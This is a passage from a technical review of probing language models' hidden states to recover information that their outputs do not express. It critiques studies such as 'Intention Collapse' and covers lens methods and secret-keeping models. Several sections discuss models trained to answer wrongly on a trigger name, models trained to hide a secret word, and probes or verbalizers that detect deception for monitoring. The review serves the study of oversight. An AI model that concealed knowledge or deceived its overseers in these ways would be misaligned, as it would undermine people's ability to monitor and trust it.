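The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true has the same loss as one that labels them all correctly, so choosing the right end requires some outside information.

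A more serious objection is that many other properties satisfy the same logic. If each question also mentions whether a character called Alice thinks the answer is yes, a probe can be perfectly consistent and confident while tracking her opinion, by giving a high probability to the version she would agree with. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes this criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalization removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording, and that CCS then assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar pairs and normalizing within each group, which can also remove other distracting features.

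*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates the search for consistent directions as an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved directly. The original method instead trains a probe from a random starting point. A better solver finds consistent directions more reliably, but consistency alone cannot identify which of them represents the truth. That requires examples in which the truth differs from alternatives such as a character's opinion or the model's own answer.

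### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They therefore knew both the right answer and the answer the model had learned to give. They trained probes on prompts where the model was truthful and tested them on prompts where it was not. Linear probes usually still indicated the right answer, especially in the middle layers.

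This directly tests whether the states contain an answer that the output contradicts, but it measures loss less directly. Suppose such a model always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions about Bob. A reader who knows this can reverse each answer, so the output still carries the full bit. If half of the prompts are about Bob and the reader cannot tell which, the answer carries no information about the truth. The loss therefore depends on what the reader knows about the model, which an output baseline should specify.

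It is also uncertain how far the result applies to models that were not trained to make errors. The models in the experiment had learned a wrong rule in addition to a correct one, with a visible cue for switching between them. A model that learned a false belief in ordinary training may have no correct answer in its hidden states for a probe to find.

Another risk of training a probe only on truthful examples is that it may learn to detect the model's answer instead of the truth, since the two always match in those examples. Only deceptive examples can show which one it learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* addresses this by adding labeled deceptive examples to the training data. The researchers tested this in a single game with one-token answers. They point out that a developer monitoring a model for deception may have no labeled deceptive examples if the model has not yet been caught.

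## A study that applies the measures together

In the single-author preprint *Intention Collapse*, Vera measured entropy, effective dimensionality and recoverability on the same hidden states. The first version appeared on 3 January 2026, and a revision with a larger experiment followed on 23 January. Vera argues that a model can hold useful information just before it starts writing and then fail to express it, but most of the paper's measurements are also compatible with simpler explanations.

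### The framework

Vera calls the pre-collapse state the intention state, *I*. A "collapse operator" κ turns this state into the text *y*:

$$y = \kappa_\theta(I, \xi)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and ξ for whatever varies in decoding, such as random draws. The revised study uses greedy decoding, so ξ has no effect.

The notation leaves out the attention cache, which also affects later tokens. Vera describes the map as many-to-one and therefore lossy, but how much information the text loses depends on the target.

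The framework treats methods for improving reasoning as ways of changing *I* before the model writes. For example, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. Vera expects this training to raise both effective dimensionality and recoverability, but the experiments vary only the prompt, so they do not test this. The paper does not claim that language models have conscious intentions.

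### Intention entropy

Intention entropy is the next-token entropy just before the model chooses its first output token. Measuring it takes one run of the model and no labels. If the model gives one token a probability of 93% and another 7%, the entropy is 0.37 bits. An entropy of 4.5 bits corresponds to about 23 equally likely tokens.

A low value means that the model puts most of its probability on one first token, which may have little to do with the answer. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the first token is probably part of the answer, so the entropy partly reflects uncertainty about the answer. After "Solution:", the first token is the opening word of an explanation. The entropy is then 3 bits if the model is equally likely to open with any of eight words, even if all eight lead to the right answer, and zero if the model always opens with "To", even if it goes on to make a mistake.

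For word problems, the study's direct-answer prompt ends in "Answer:" and its chain-of-thought prompt ends in "Solution:". Vera acknowledges that the wording near the end of a prompt can change the entropy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Vera interprets the measure as the spread of possible continuations rather than as uncertainty about the answer.

For multiple-choice questions, one could compute the entropy over the option letters alone. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03, 0.005 and 0.005, and other words share the remaining 0.9. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.1 gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 1.4 bits out of a possible 2. Vera recommends this version but did not save the probabilities needed to compute it.

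### The first version

The first experiment used one model, Mistral 7B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, and 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model received each problem three times, with instructions to answer directly, to write a chain of thought, or to write loosely related musings about mathematics without solving the problem. The third prompt, called "babble", was meant to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of writing more text.

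With chain of thought, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 53% and intention entropy fell from 1.42 to 0.37 bits. The probe that predicted whether an answer would be right had an AUROC of 0.65 with chain of thought and 0.56 for direct answers.

Entropy may have fallen under the chain-of-thought prompt only because explanations have a more predictable first word than answers do, not because the model was more certain. It is also hard to tell from the two AUROCs whether the prompt made the hidden states more informative, because one probe predicted success without written reasoning and the other predicted success with it. The first probe also had very few successes to learn from, since only 11 of the 200 answers in the direct condition were right.

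The babble condition does not resolve these doubts. All three measures use hidden states from before the first output token, so the length of the output cannot affect them, and a prompt can change them only through its wording. The condition could still show whether extra text improves accuracy, but it is a poor test of this on GSM8K because the prompt there tells the model not to solve the problem. Vera describes it as a partial control.

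### The revised version

The revised study covers instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, again with weights rounded to 4 bits. It keeps GSM8K and adds two multiple-choice benchmarks, AQUA-RAT (mathematical word problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Vera describes ARC-Challenge as a test of abstract reasoning and credits it to François Chollet, who created a different benchmark with the same acronym. The difference matters because written reasoning may help less with a question about a scientific fact than with an abstract puzzle.

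Each model answered 200 questions from each benchmark with each of the three prompts. The main results compare direct answers with chain of thought (CoT). Asterisks mark AUROCs whose 95% confidence interval excludes 0.5.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, direct → CoT (%) | Entropy, direct → CoT (bits) | AUROC with CoT [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 11.0 → 50.0 | 2.39 → 0.37 | 0.56 [0.49, 0.64] |
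| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 → 79.5 | 1.57 → 4.53 | 0.56 [0.46, 0.65] |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.5 → 41.5 | 0.67 → 2.21 | 0.65* [0.57, 0.73] |
| AQUA-RAT | Mistral 7B | 6.5 → 13.0 | 2.85 → 0.49 | 0.54 [0.42, 0.66] |
| AQUA-RAT | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 → 14.5 | 3.27 → 4.56 | 0.61* [0.51, 0.72] |
| AQUA-RAT | Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.0 → 63.5 | 1.24 → 2.53 | 0.58 [0.49, 0.66] |
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral 7B | 68.0 → 66.5 | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.52 [0.43, 0.60] |
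| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 → 45.0 | 0.98 → 4.27 | 0.53 [0.45, 0.61] |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.0 → 52.0 | 0.67 → 1.57 | 0.69* [0.61, 0.76] |

#### Accuracy

Chain of thought raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 47.3%, but its effect varied widely between benchmarks. It raised accuracy by about 42 percentage points on GSM8K and 11 on AQUA-RAT, and lowered it by 13.5 on ARC-Challenge. Vera reports that it made all three models worse on ARC-Challenge, but Mistral's drop was only three questions out of 200, and the study did not test whether the differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

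#### Entropy

Entropy fell on every benchmark for Mistral and rose on every benchmark for Llama and Qwen. (The text says some of Qwen's direct-answer entropies are missing, but the table lists them all.) Vera labels the first pattern "collapse-first" and the second "explore-then-commit". These names suggest a process over time, but the paper says they refer only to the difference between two prompts at a single position.

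Changes in entropy did not track changes in accuracy. On AQUA-RAT, entropy rose by 1.29 bits for both Llama and Qwen, but Llama's accuracy halved and Qwen's nearly tripled. With chain of thought on GSM8K, Llama had one of the highest entropies in the table, 4.53 bits, and the highest accuracy of any model. Vera also found that entropy only weakly predicted which problems a model would solve.

Mistral's results on GSM8K also changed between versions. Its chain-of-thought entropy stayed at 0.37 bits, but its direct-answer entropy rose from 1.42 to 2.39 bits, so the apparent effect of chain of thought on entropy nearly doubled, from about 1 bit to 2 bits. Direct-answer accuracy also rose, from 5.5% to 11%. A change in the wording of the direct-answer prompt could explain these changes, though a different sample of problems may also have contributed.

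#### Dimensionality

The revised version gives little information about effective dimensionality. It plots the estimated participation ratio against the number of problems and refers to a table of individual values, but the main results table leaves them out. Readers therefore cannot check whether dimensionality is related to accuracy, entropy or AUROC across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

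#### Recoverability

Three of the nine AUROCs have intervals that exclude 0.5, two of them for Qwen. Mistral's AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.65 in the first version to 0.56 in the revised one, where its interval includes 0.5. The paper's robustness table lists different AUROCs for the same conditions. The main table has no AUROCs for direct answers, so it cannot show whether chain of thought made success easier to predict.

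Recoverability does not closely track entropy either. Mistral's three chain-of-thought entropies are the lowest in the table and two of Llama's are among the highest, but the AUROCs for all five are between 0.52 and 0.56.

Vera also trained probes on the states from one prompt and tested them on the states from another. These probes often did worse than probes trained and tested on the same prompt, and Vera takes this as evidence that different prompts lead the model to encode the signal along different directions. Another possible reason is that the target changes with the prompt. Qwen's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 29 points, so many questions count as successes with one prompt and failures with the other. A probe could therefore fail to transfer even if it finds the same property in both sets of states.

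### Does the signal come apart from behavior?

Vera's main evidence for unexpressed information is Qwen's result on ARC-Challenge. With chain of thought, Qwen's accuracy fell from 81% to 52%, but a probe on its pre-collapse states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.69, which answers would be right. The paper concludes that the states contain information that Qwen fails to turn into a correct choice.

This does not follow, because the probe predicts whether Qwen's answer will be right. A probe can rank right answers above wrong ones at almost any level of model accuracy. If a model got only 20 of 200 questions right and a probe gave those 20 the highest scores, the probe's AUROC would be 1. An AUROC of 0.69 alongside an accuracy of 52% therefore needs no special explanation.

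Nor does it show that Qwen knew the answers it got wrong. Suppose that a model is familiar with the topics of 60% of the questions and gets 70% of those right. It knows nothing about the other 40% and guesses among four options, so it gets a quarter of them right. Its overall accuracy is 52%. A probe that detects only whether the topic is familiar has an AUROC of 0.72:

$$0.81\times0.625+\tfrac12\,(0.81\times0.375+0.19\times0.625)\approx0.72$$

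Familiar topics account for 81% of the right answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones. This invented model has a slightly higher AUROC than Qwen, but it has no hidden answers to the unfamiliar questions.

#### Predicting success from the question

Other studies show how much of such a score can come from the question itself. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including some from the same three families. They averaged the hidden states for questions that a model got right, subtracted the average for questions it got wrong, and used the resulting direction as a probe. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text that a separate OpenAI model produced. On trivia questions, this classifier predicted success slightly better than the probe, although it had no access to the tested models' hidden states.

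The probe did better when both methods were trained on trivia and tested on other kinds of factual questions. For example, its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than the best alternative's on questions about the birth years of notable people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the states contain a signal about the model's own abilities that the question text lacks. Vera tested each probe on the benchmark it was trained on and did not compare the probes with a text classifier, which may do just as well in that setting.

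Features as simple as prompt length can help predict whether a model will succeed. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted with an AUROC of 0.657 whether a model's program would pass its tests, while a probe on the state at the last prompt token reached 0.881. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that length predicted better than a linear probe for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems, at 0.73 against 0.68. Qwen's 0.69 on ARC-Challenge is in the same range as these scores for length, so it could reflect little more than the length or topic of the questions.

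#### Accuracy and recoverability in other models

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found the reverse of Qwen's pattern. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its low, medium and high reasoning settings and took a majority vote over five answers. From the low to the high setting, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the states before the answer fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the signal was probably still present but harder to recover with a linear probe.

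They also found that pre-collapse states track how difficult humans find a problem. Probes reached a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty ratings based on students' results in a mathematics competition, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with success rates fell as the model reasoned for longer.

#### Better evidence from the answers

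Qwen's two accuracy figures are better evidence of unexpressed knowledge than the AUROC. Qwen answered 162 of the 200 ARC-Challenge questions correctly with the direct prompt and 104 with chain of thought. So for at least 58 questions, it gave the right option when asked directly and was marked wrong when asked to reason first. Some of the direct answers may have been lucky guesses, but probably not most.

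Vera did not train a probe to predict the correct option from the chain-of-thought states. If such a probe succeeded on these questions, it would show that the right answer was recoverable just before Qwen wrote something else.

### Format as a rival explanation

Before looking for lost knowledge, one has to rule out that Qwen gave the right answer in a form the scoring program rejected. For multiple-choice questions, the program marked any output wrong if it did not find exactly one valid option letter in it.

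If Qwen's reasoning still led to the right option 81% of the time, but 36% of its outputs failed this check regardless of difficulty, its measured accuracy would be 52%. Formatting failures would then explain the whole drop. Vera raises this possibility and writes that the results tables include compliance rates (the share of outputs with a single valid letter), but none of the tables has them.

Results on AQUA-RAT suggest that many outputs failed the check. Each question has five options, so a model that always picked a letter at random would get about 20% right. Mistral scored 6.5% with direct answers and 13% with chain of thought, and Llama scored 14.5% with chain of thought. If Mistral's valid direct answers were at least as accurate as random guesses, at most about a third of its direct outputs contained a valid letter.

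The prompt may have contributed to the problem. As printed in the paper, the chain-of-thought template for multiple-choice questions ends with the labels "Reasoning:" and "Final answer:", with nothing between them. If the program sent the template in this form, the model started writing after "Final answer:" and could have either given a letter at once or written its reasoning where the letter belonged.

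Llama's entropy on these prompts points to the second possibility. Five equally likely letters have an entropy of 2.32 bits, or 3.32 if each can appear with or without a leading space. Llama's average was 4.27 bits on ARC-Challenge and 4.56 on AQUA-RAT. Much of the probability must therefore have been on tokens other than option letters.

The limit on output length is another possible cause. The program stopped chain-of-thought outputs after 512 tokens, so a long explanation could end before the model named an option. If longer questions led to longer explanations and more of them were cut off, a probe could predict "failure" by detecting the length of the question. Its AUROC would be above 0.5 even if every unfinished explanation would have reached the right option.

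One remedy is to restrict the first token after the reasoning to the option letters. Vera objects that this changes the collapse operator, which is the object of study, but the restriction would still show how much of the loss comes from formatting. A second remedy is to ask the same questions in both free-response and multiple-choice form. The study tries to isolate the effect of format by comparing GSM8K with AQUA-RAT, but these benchmarks contain different problems, so a difference in scores could come from the questions instead.

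### The missing test of loss

None of these experiments measures information loss, because none predicts the same target from both the hidden states and the output. Vera proposes such a test but does not run it. The researcher would take models trained to make systematic errors, like those of Mallen and colleagues, and use probes to recover the correct answer, or a key step toward it, from the pre-collapse states. The researcher would then compare the results with what the output reveals. Vera predicts that recoverability will be 20–50% higher before collapse than after, and that methods in which a model revises its own drafts will narrow the gap. Vera estimates that the test would take about 15 hours on a graphics processor.

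The predicted 20–50% could mean percentage points or a relative difference, and the measure it applies to is not specified. A gap would be expected in models trained to give wrong answers, so finding one would mainly confirm that the method can detect a loss.

No independent replication or published critique of the study seems to have appeared by October 2026, although Vera has released the code. Two later papers make comparisons that come closer to the proposed test.

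*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) compares probes with output probabilities on multiple-choice questions, using base models, trained only to predict text, and versions of them trained to follow instructions. The probability of the correct option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.558 to 0.748 in the base models. On average, instruction tuning raised this AUROC by 0.29 but raised the AUROC of a probe on the last-layer state by only 0.08. The paper concludes that tuning changes the hidden states somewhat and the step from state to output much more.

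This supports Vera's general idea that the step from state to output deserves separate study. However, the output score requires the answer key, because it uses the probability of the correct option, whereas a trained probe does not. The near-perfect output scores therefore do not mean that a reader could detect errors more easily from the output than from the hidden states.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using a model that runs the same layers several times. One test covers 412 answers, 45 of them incorrect, that had not stated a result within their first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states up to that point predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. DeBERTa, a separate language model trained to make the same prediction from text, reached 0.770. The 95% interval for the difference runs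 from −0.081 to 0.054, so the test found no clear advantage for the hidden states. A second text-based predictor, built on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, reached only 0.552. If the study had used only that predictor for comparison, the hidden states would have appeared to hold much more information than the text.

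## Comparing hidden states with what the output shows

Studies that compare how well hidden states and outputs predict the same target differ widely in what they use as the output, from the logits of two tokens to pages of written reasoning. If hidden states predict the target better than a narrow output does, that advantage may disappear when they are compared with a fuller one.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

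Some comparisons first convert the hidden state into token scores, so it has the same form as the output. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by applying the unembedding step early. It gives the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to read middle layers that the unembedding step cannot decode directly. For each layer *l*, they train a matrix *A*<sub>l</sub> and a vector *b*<sub>l</sub> that translate the state into the form the top layer uses. If *W* is the unembedding matrix and "norm" the model's final normalization, the two lenses compute

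$$z^{\text{logit}}_l = W^\top\,\text{norm}(x^l), \qquad z^{\text{tuned}}_l = W^\top\,\text{norm}(A_l x^l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts *A*<sub>l</sub> and *b*<sub>l</sub> so that the resulting probabilities come as close as possible to the model's actual output.

Applying a lens to every layer gives a trajectory of logits for each token. Fedzechkina and colleagues plotted these trajectories for yes-or-no questions about photographs. The leading answer often switched between "yes" and "no" in the early and middle layers before settling. It switched more often when the image was noisy or the object was inconspicuous.

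### Yes-or-no questions about images

In their main experiment, Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much information about an image remains in the logits of Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. One set of images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors, two sizes and two materials. A typical question was whether the image contained a blue sphere.

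The researchers trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image from the hidden states, from tuned-lens trajectories and from the logits of *k* tokens. They varied *k* from two ("Yes" and "No") to 15*L*, where *L* is the model's number of layers (33 to 41). They also simulated a commercial service that reveals only the 20 highest logits for each question.

The table shows results for Qwen. The first four columns give the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible values) for attributes of the object in the question. The last column gives the average error in the number of other objects, so lower is better.

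| Input to the probe | Color | Shape | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Logits for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Logits for all spellings of yes and no | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| *L* logits | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| 2*L* logits | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
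| 15*L* logits | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 15*L* logits, only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| Tuned-lens trajectories for "Yes" and "No" | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The logits for "Yes" and "No" held almost no information about the object's appearance. A probe given 2*L* logits (about 70 to 80 numbers) predicted the color as well as a probe given the hidden state. With 15*L* logits, it came within 0.02 of the hidden-state probe on all four attributes.

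Some of this information comes from the question. Every question names the object's shape, and most add one other attribute, so a probe could score well on shape without any information from the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared questions that mentioned the color, material or size with questions that did not. Probes predicted mentioned attributes more accurately, but they also predicted unmentioned ones above chance from the spellings of yes and no, and with high accuracy from *L*/2 logits.

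#### Why more logits help

The logit of token *j* is the dot product of the top-layer vector *x*, after normalization, with a column *w*<sub>j</sub> of the unembedding matrix. A linear probe on *k* logits with weights *a*<sub>j</sub> therefore computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j z_j = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j w_j\Big)\cdot x$$

A linear probe on *k* logits is also a linear probe on the top-layer vector *x*, but its weights must be a combination of the *k* corresponding columns of the unembedding matrix. More logits let the probe use more directions. If *k* reaches the size of the hidden state and the columns are linearly independent, the probe can use every direction, and the logits contain everything that a linear probe could read from *x*. In the experiment, a few hundred logits were enough to recover most of the information about the object.

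#### The rest of the image

Facts about the background objects were harder to recover from the logits. The probes predicted four attributes of these objects, each with a chance accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy from the best hidden layer ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 across the three models, well short of the "near-ceiling accuracy" that Fedzechkina and colleagues describe. With two logits, accuracy was at chance for all four attributes. With 15*L* logits, the widest set, Qwen's accuracy rose to 0.75 and 0.72 on two attributes but stayed at about 0.50 on the other two, which the probes predicted from its hidden states with accuracies of 0.67 and 0.65.

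The researchers also used photographs from the MSCOCO collection and tried to predict whether a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. For Qwen, accuracy was 0.94 from the hidden states, 0.50 from two logits, 0.73 from 2*L* and 0.92 from 13*L*. The pattern was the same for the other two models. Several hundred logits were therefore almost as informative as the hidden states about whether a person was present, while a single answer gave no indication.

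The paper overstates how much information the two-logit output contains. It reports that even these two logits predict the amount and type of noise in an image "with high accuracy". But for CLEVR, the logits reduced the squared error in predicting the amount of noise by less than a quarter. Predicting the type of noise from Qwen's logits gave an accuracy of 0.37, when guessing would give 0.33.

The comparison with the tuned lens is closer. Trajectories for two tokens across *L* layers contain 2*L* numbers, the same as 2*L* final logits. In Qwen, the final logits predicted the object's color better than the trajectories did, and the number of other objects slightly worse. The lens may be at a disadvantage because the researchers trained it on text alone and then applied it to questions about images.

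Probes given only the top 20 logits recovered much less information than probes given a fixed set of several hundred, but they still predicted most attributes of the object better than chance. In tests on two of the CLEVR targets, probes beat chance after training on about 100 questions, and their accuracy leveled off at around 5,000 questions. A service that returns a few logits with each answer can therefore leak image details that the answer does not mention.

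### Grammar before the model expresses it

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an even narrower output, the model's preference between two tokens. The researchers used saved copies of Pythia models from different stages of training. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B scored "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher.

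The preference depends only on the difference between two logits. With *h* for the normalized top-layer vector, it is

$$m = h\cdot(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

Suppose the vectors for singular and plural subjects differ along some direction *u*. If *u* is perpendicular to *w*<sub>are</sub> − *w*<sub>is</sub>, this difference does not affect *m*. A linear probe can still find *u* from labeled examples, but the model's choice between "are" and "is" depends on *w*<sub>are</sub> and *w*<sub>is</sub>, two matrix columns learned in training.

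He and colleagues tested this on 320 simple prompts in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, about 0.4% through training, a logistic probe predicted almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's own choice of verb was still at chance (50%). Replacing its unembedding matrix with one from another intermediate stage of training did not help, even when the researchers scored all the matrices and picked the best.

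Since the prompt contains the subject, a probe might succeed by memorizing which nouns are plural. To prevent this, the researchers kept all prompts with the same noun in the same part of the data split. Probes trained on only the prompt's tokens or on random numbers stayed near chance, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56. The probe's early lead also appeared in a broader set of agreement tests in Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, wherever the probe had scored near chance on the untrained model. So the information became easier to read in the hidden states before it influenced the choice of verb.

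#### The effect on ordinary prediction

The unembedding matrix also lagged behind the hidden states on ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, He and colleagues combined early hidden states from Pythia-1B with the matrix from training step 1,000. The later matrix reduced the next-token loss by 1.50 nats for states from step 256, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5. For states from step 512, it reduced the loss by only 0.15 nats.

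The evidence from the final matrix is less clear. Applying that matrix to Pythia-1B's states at step 1,000 raised accuracy on the agreement prompts from 0.800 to 0.925. But rotating it to match the early matrix as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 0.566. The improvement therefore depended on the final matrix's orientation relative to the early states.

To test whether the matrix's learning speed affects the gap between probe and output, they trained small models with 31 million parameters, changing only the matrix's learning rate. The quantity to predict was now how common the next token was. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact timing is uncertain.

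The full next-token distribution may still have carried the subject's number. A linear probe on all the logits could read it as long as the unembedding matrix preserves the direction for number, but He and colleagues did not train such a probe. They showed that the choice between two verbs can hide information, and that the gap is largest early in training.

### Removing what the model's confidence already shows

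Probes that predict errors may mostly detect the model's confidence, which is already visible in the output probabilities. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much of a probe's success remains after accounting for this. The probe predicts the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia articles, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael represents the output by a single number, the probability of the model's most likely token, and controls for both this number and the norm (length) of the hidden-state vector.

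#### Partial correlation

The method relies on partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what each shares with a third. With *x* for the probe's score, *y* for the loss and *z* for confidence, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, the probe's score correlates at 0.5 with the loss and −0.6 with confidence, and the loss correlates at −0.7 with confidence. Confidence alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between score and loss. The partial correlation, controlling for confidence, is 0.08/0.57, or 0.14, so confidence explains most of the original correlation between score and loss.

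When there are two controls, Carmichael replaces all values with their ranks, fits a linear regression of each quantity on the controls, and correlates the residuals. Using ranks makes the result less sensitive to extreme values.

#### How much remains

For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after both controls. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). A raw probe score can therefore greatly exaggerate how much information hidden states carry beyond the output, although these percentages measure the fall in correlation, not the amount of information in bits.

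Controls that capture more of the model's output account for more of the signal. When Carmichael added the entropy of GPT-2's next-token distribution to the controls, the partial correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211. In a separate test, a small neural network predicted the loss from the top-layer vector, which determines the whole distribution. After controlling for this prediction, confidence and norm, the partial correlation was 0.140.

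The last figure suggests that a middle layer contains information that is not as easy to extract from the top layer, but the two predictors had different training targets. The top-layer network learned to predict the loss itself, much of which confidence already explains. The middle-layer probe learned to predict whether the loss was higher than confidence and norm would suggest, which is closer to what the final test measures. Training the top-layer network on that same target would make the comparison fairer.

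The remaining signal has some practical value. Carmichael reports that, with 20% of answers flagged, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence-based monitor missed on question-answering tasks.

#### The Pythia exception

In the Pythia family, the partial correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 for six sizes, but only about 0.10 for three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads: Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and a version of Pythia 1.4B trained on text without duplicates. More complex probes did not raise the correlation for these three models to the level of the others.

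The low partial correlation means that a probe finds little information about the loss beyond what confidence and norm already provide. The hidden states may still contain a lot of information about the loss, since the value would also be low if the output left out almost none of it. For this target, a low partial correlation implies a small measured gap between state and output, but it also suggests that a probe would add little to error detection.

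The gap also changes during training. In Pythia 1.4B, the partial correlation was 0.314 after 1,000 steps and 0.106 at the end, although the model's predictions kept improving. In Pythia 1B, it fell but then recovered to 0.246.

Carmichael attributes the difference to architecture. Within Pythia, the models with 24 layers are the same ones that have 16 heads, so the data cannot separate the effects of layer count and head count. Results from other families suggest that architecture alone does not determine the outcome. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden-state size, but their partial correlations were 0.313 and 0.093.

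### Facts and secrets

So far, the output has been a token or its probabilities. For factual questions, a more natural output is a complete answer, which may take several tokens. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers in two ways, one using the probabilities the model gives to the words of an answer and the other using a probe on the model's hidden states. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often each method scored the right one higher.

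Across three open models, the hidden-state score did better than the output probabilities, by a relative margin of 40% on average. For some questions, it ranked a right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. The comparison covers much more than the model's single best answer because it uses the probability of each candidate. However, the probe learned from labeled examples, while the probabilities came directly from the model, which may account for part of the margin.

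#### Words a model conceals

Other studies use models trained to keep a secret. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, made three copies of each of four open models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without writing it.

Torrielli and colleagues read the hidden states with natural language autoencoders, which consist of two language models. The first, called the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into a short paragraph. The second tries to reconstruct the original state from this paragraph. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favors paragraphs that describe what the state contains. The researchers used verbalizers trained on the original models and did not retrain them for the copies with secrets.

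The verbalizer's paragraph contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions, depending on the model, or an average of 13 to 15 paragraphs per conversation. The word appeared in the conversation text itself in only 3 of 384 conversations.

Hints in the text could explain this result. A verbalizer might infer from the state that the conversation is about tides and the night sky, then output "moon", which any reader could guess. The researchers therefore looked separately at positions before the reply, where the three copies of a model had received the same text.

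| Original model | Paragraphs naming the copy's own word (%) | Paragraphs naming another copy's word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The text is the same whichever copy is processing it, so the verbalizer must have used information in the hidden states that the text lacks. The prompt did not contain the word, so that information comes from the copy's weights.

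The second column gives a false-positive rate only for the other two secret words. A reader who does not know the secret would also see many other words in the paragraphs. In one example, the paragraph for the "moon" copy also mentioned a planet and the opposite of the sun. Torrielli and colleagues did not test how often such a reader would pick the right word from everything the verbalizer wrote.

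They also compared the paragraphs only with the written text. The copies may have given "moon" or "ship" unusually high probabilities without outputting them, in which case the next-token distribution would also reveal the secret. The results on images make this plausible, but nobody has measured it for these copies.

#### Descriptions of lying

The same study used the verbalizers on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. A separate model judged whether each paragraph described deception. For Gemma-3-27B, paragraphs were judged to describe deception at 3.3% of positions in dishonest replies and 0.4% in honest ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 4.5% and 0.6%.

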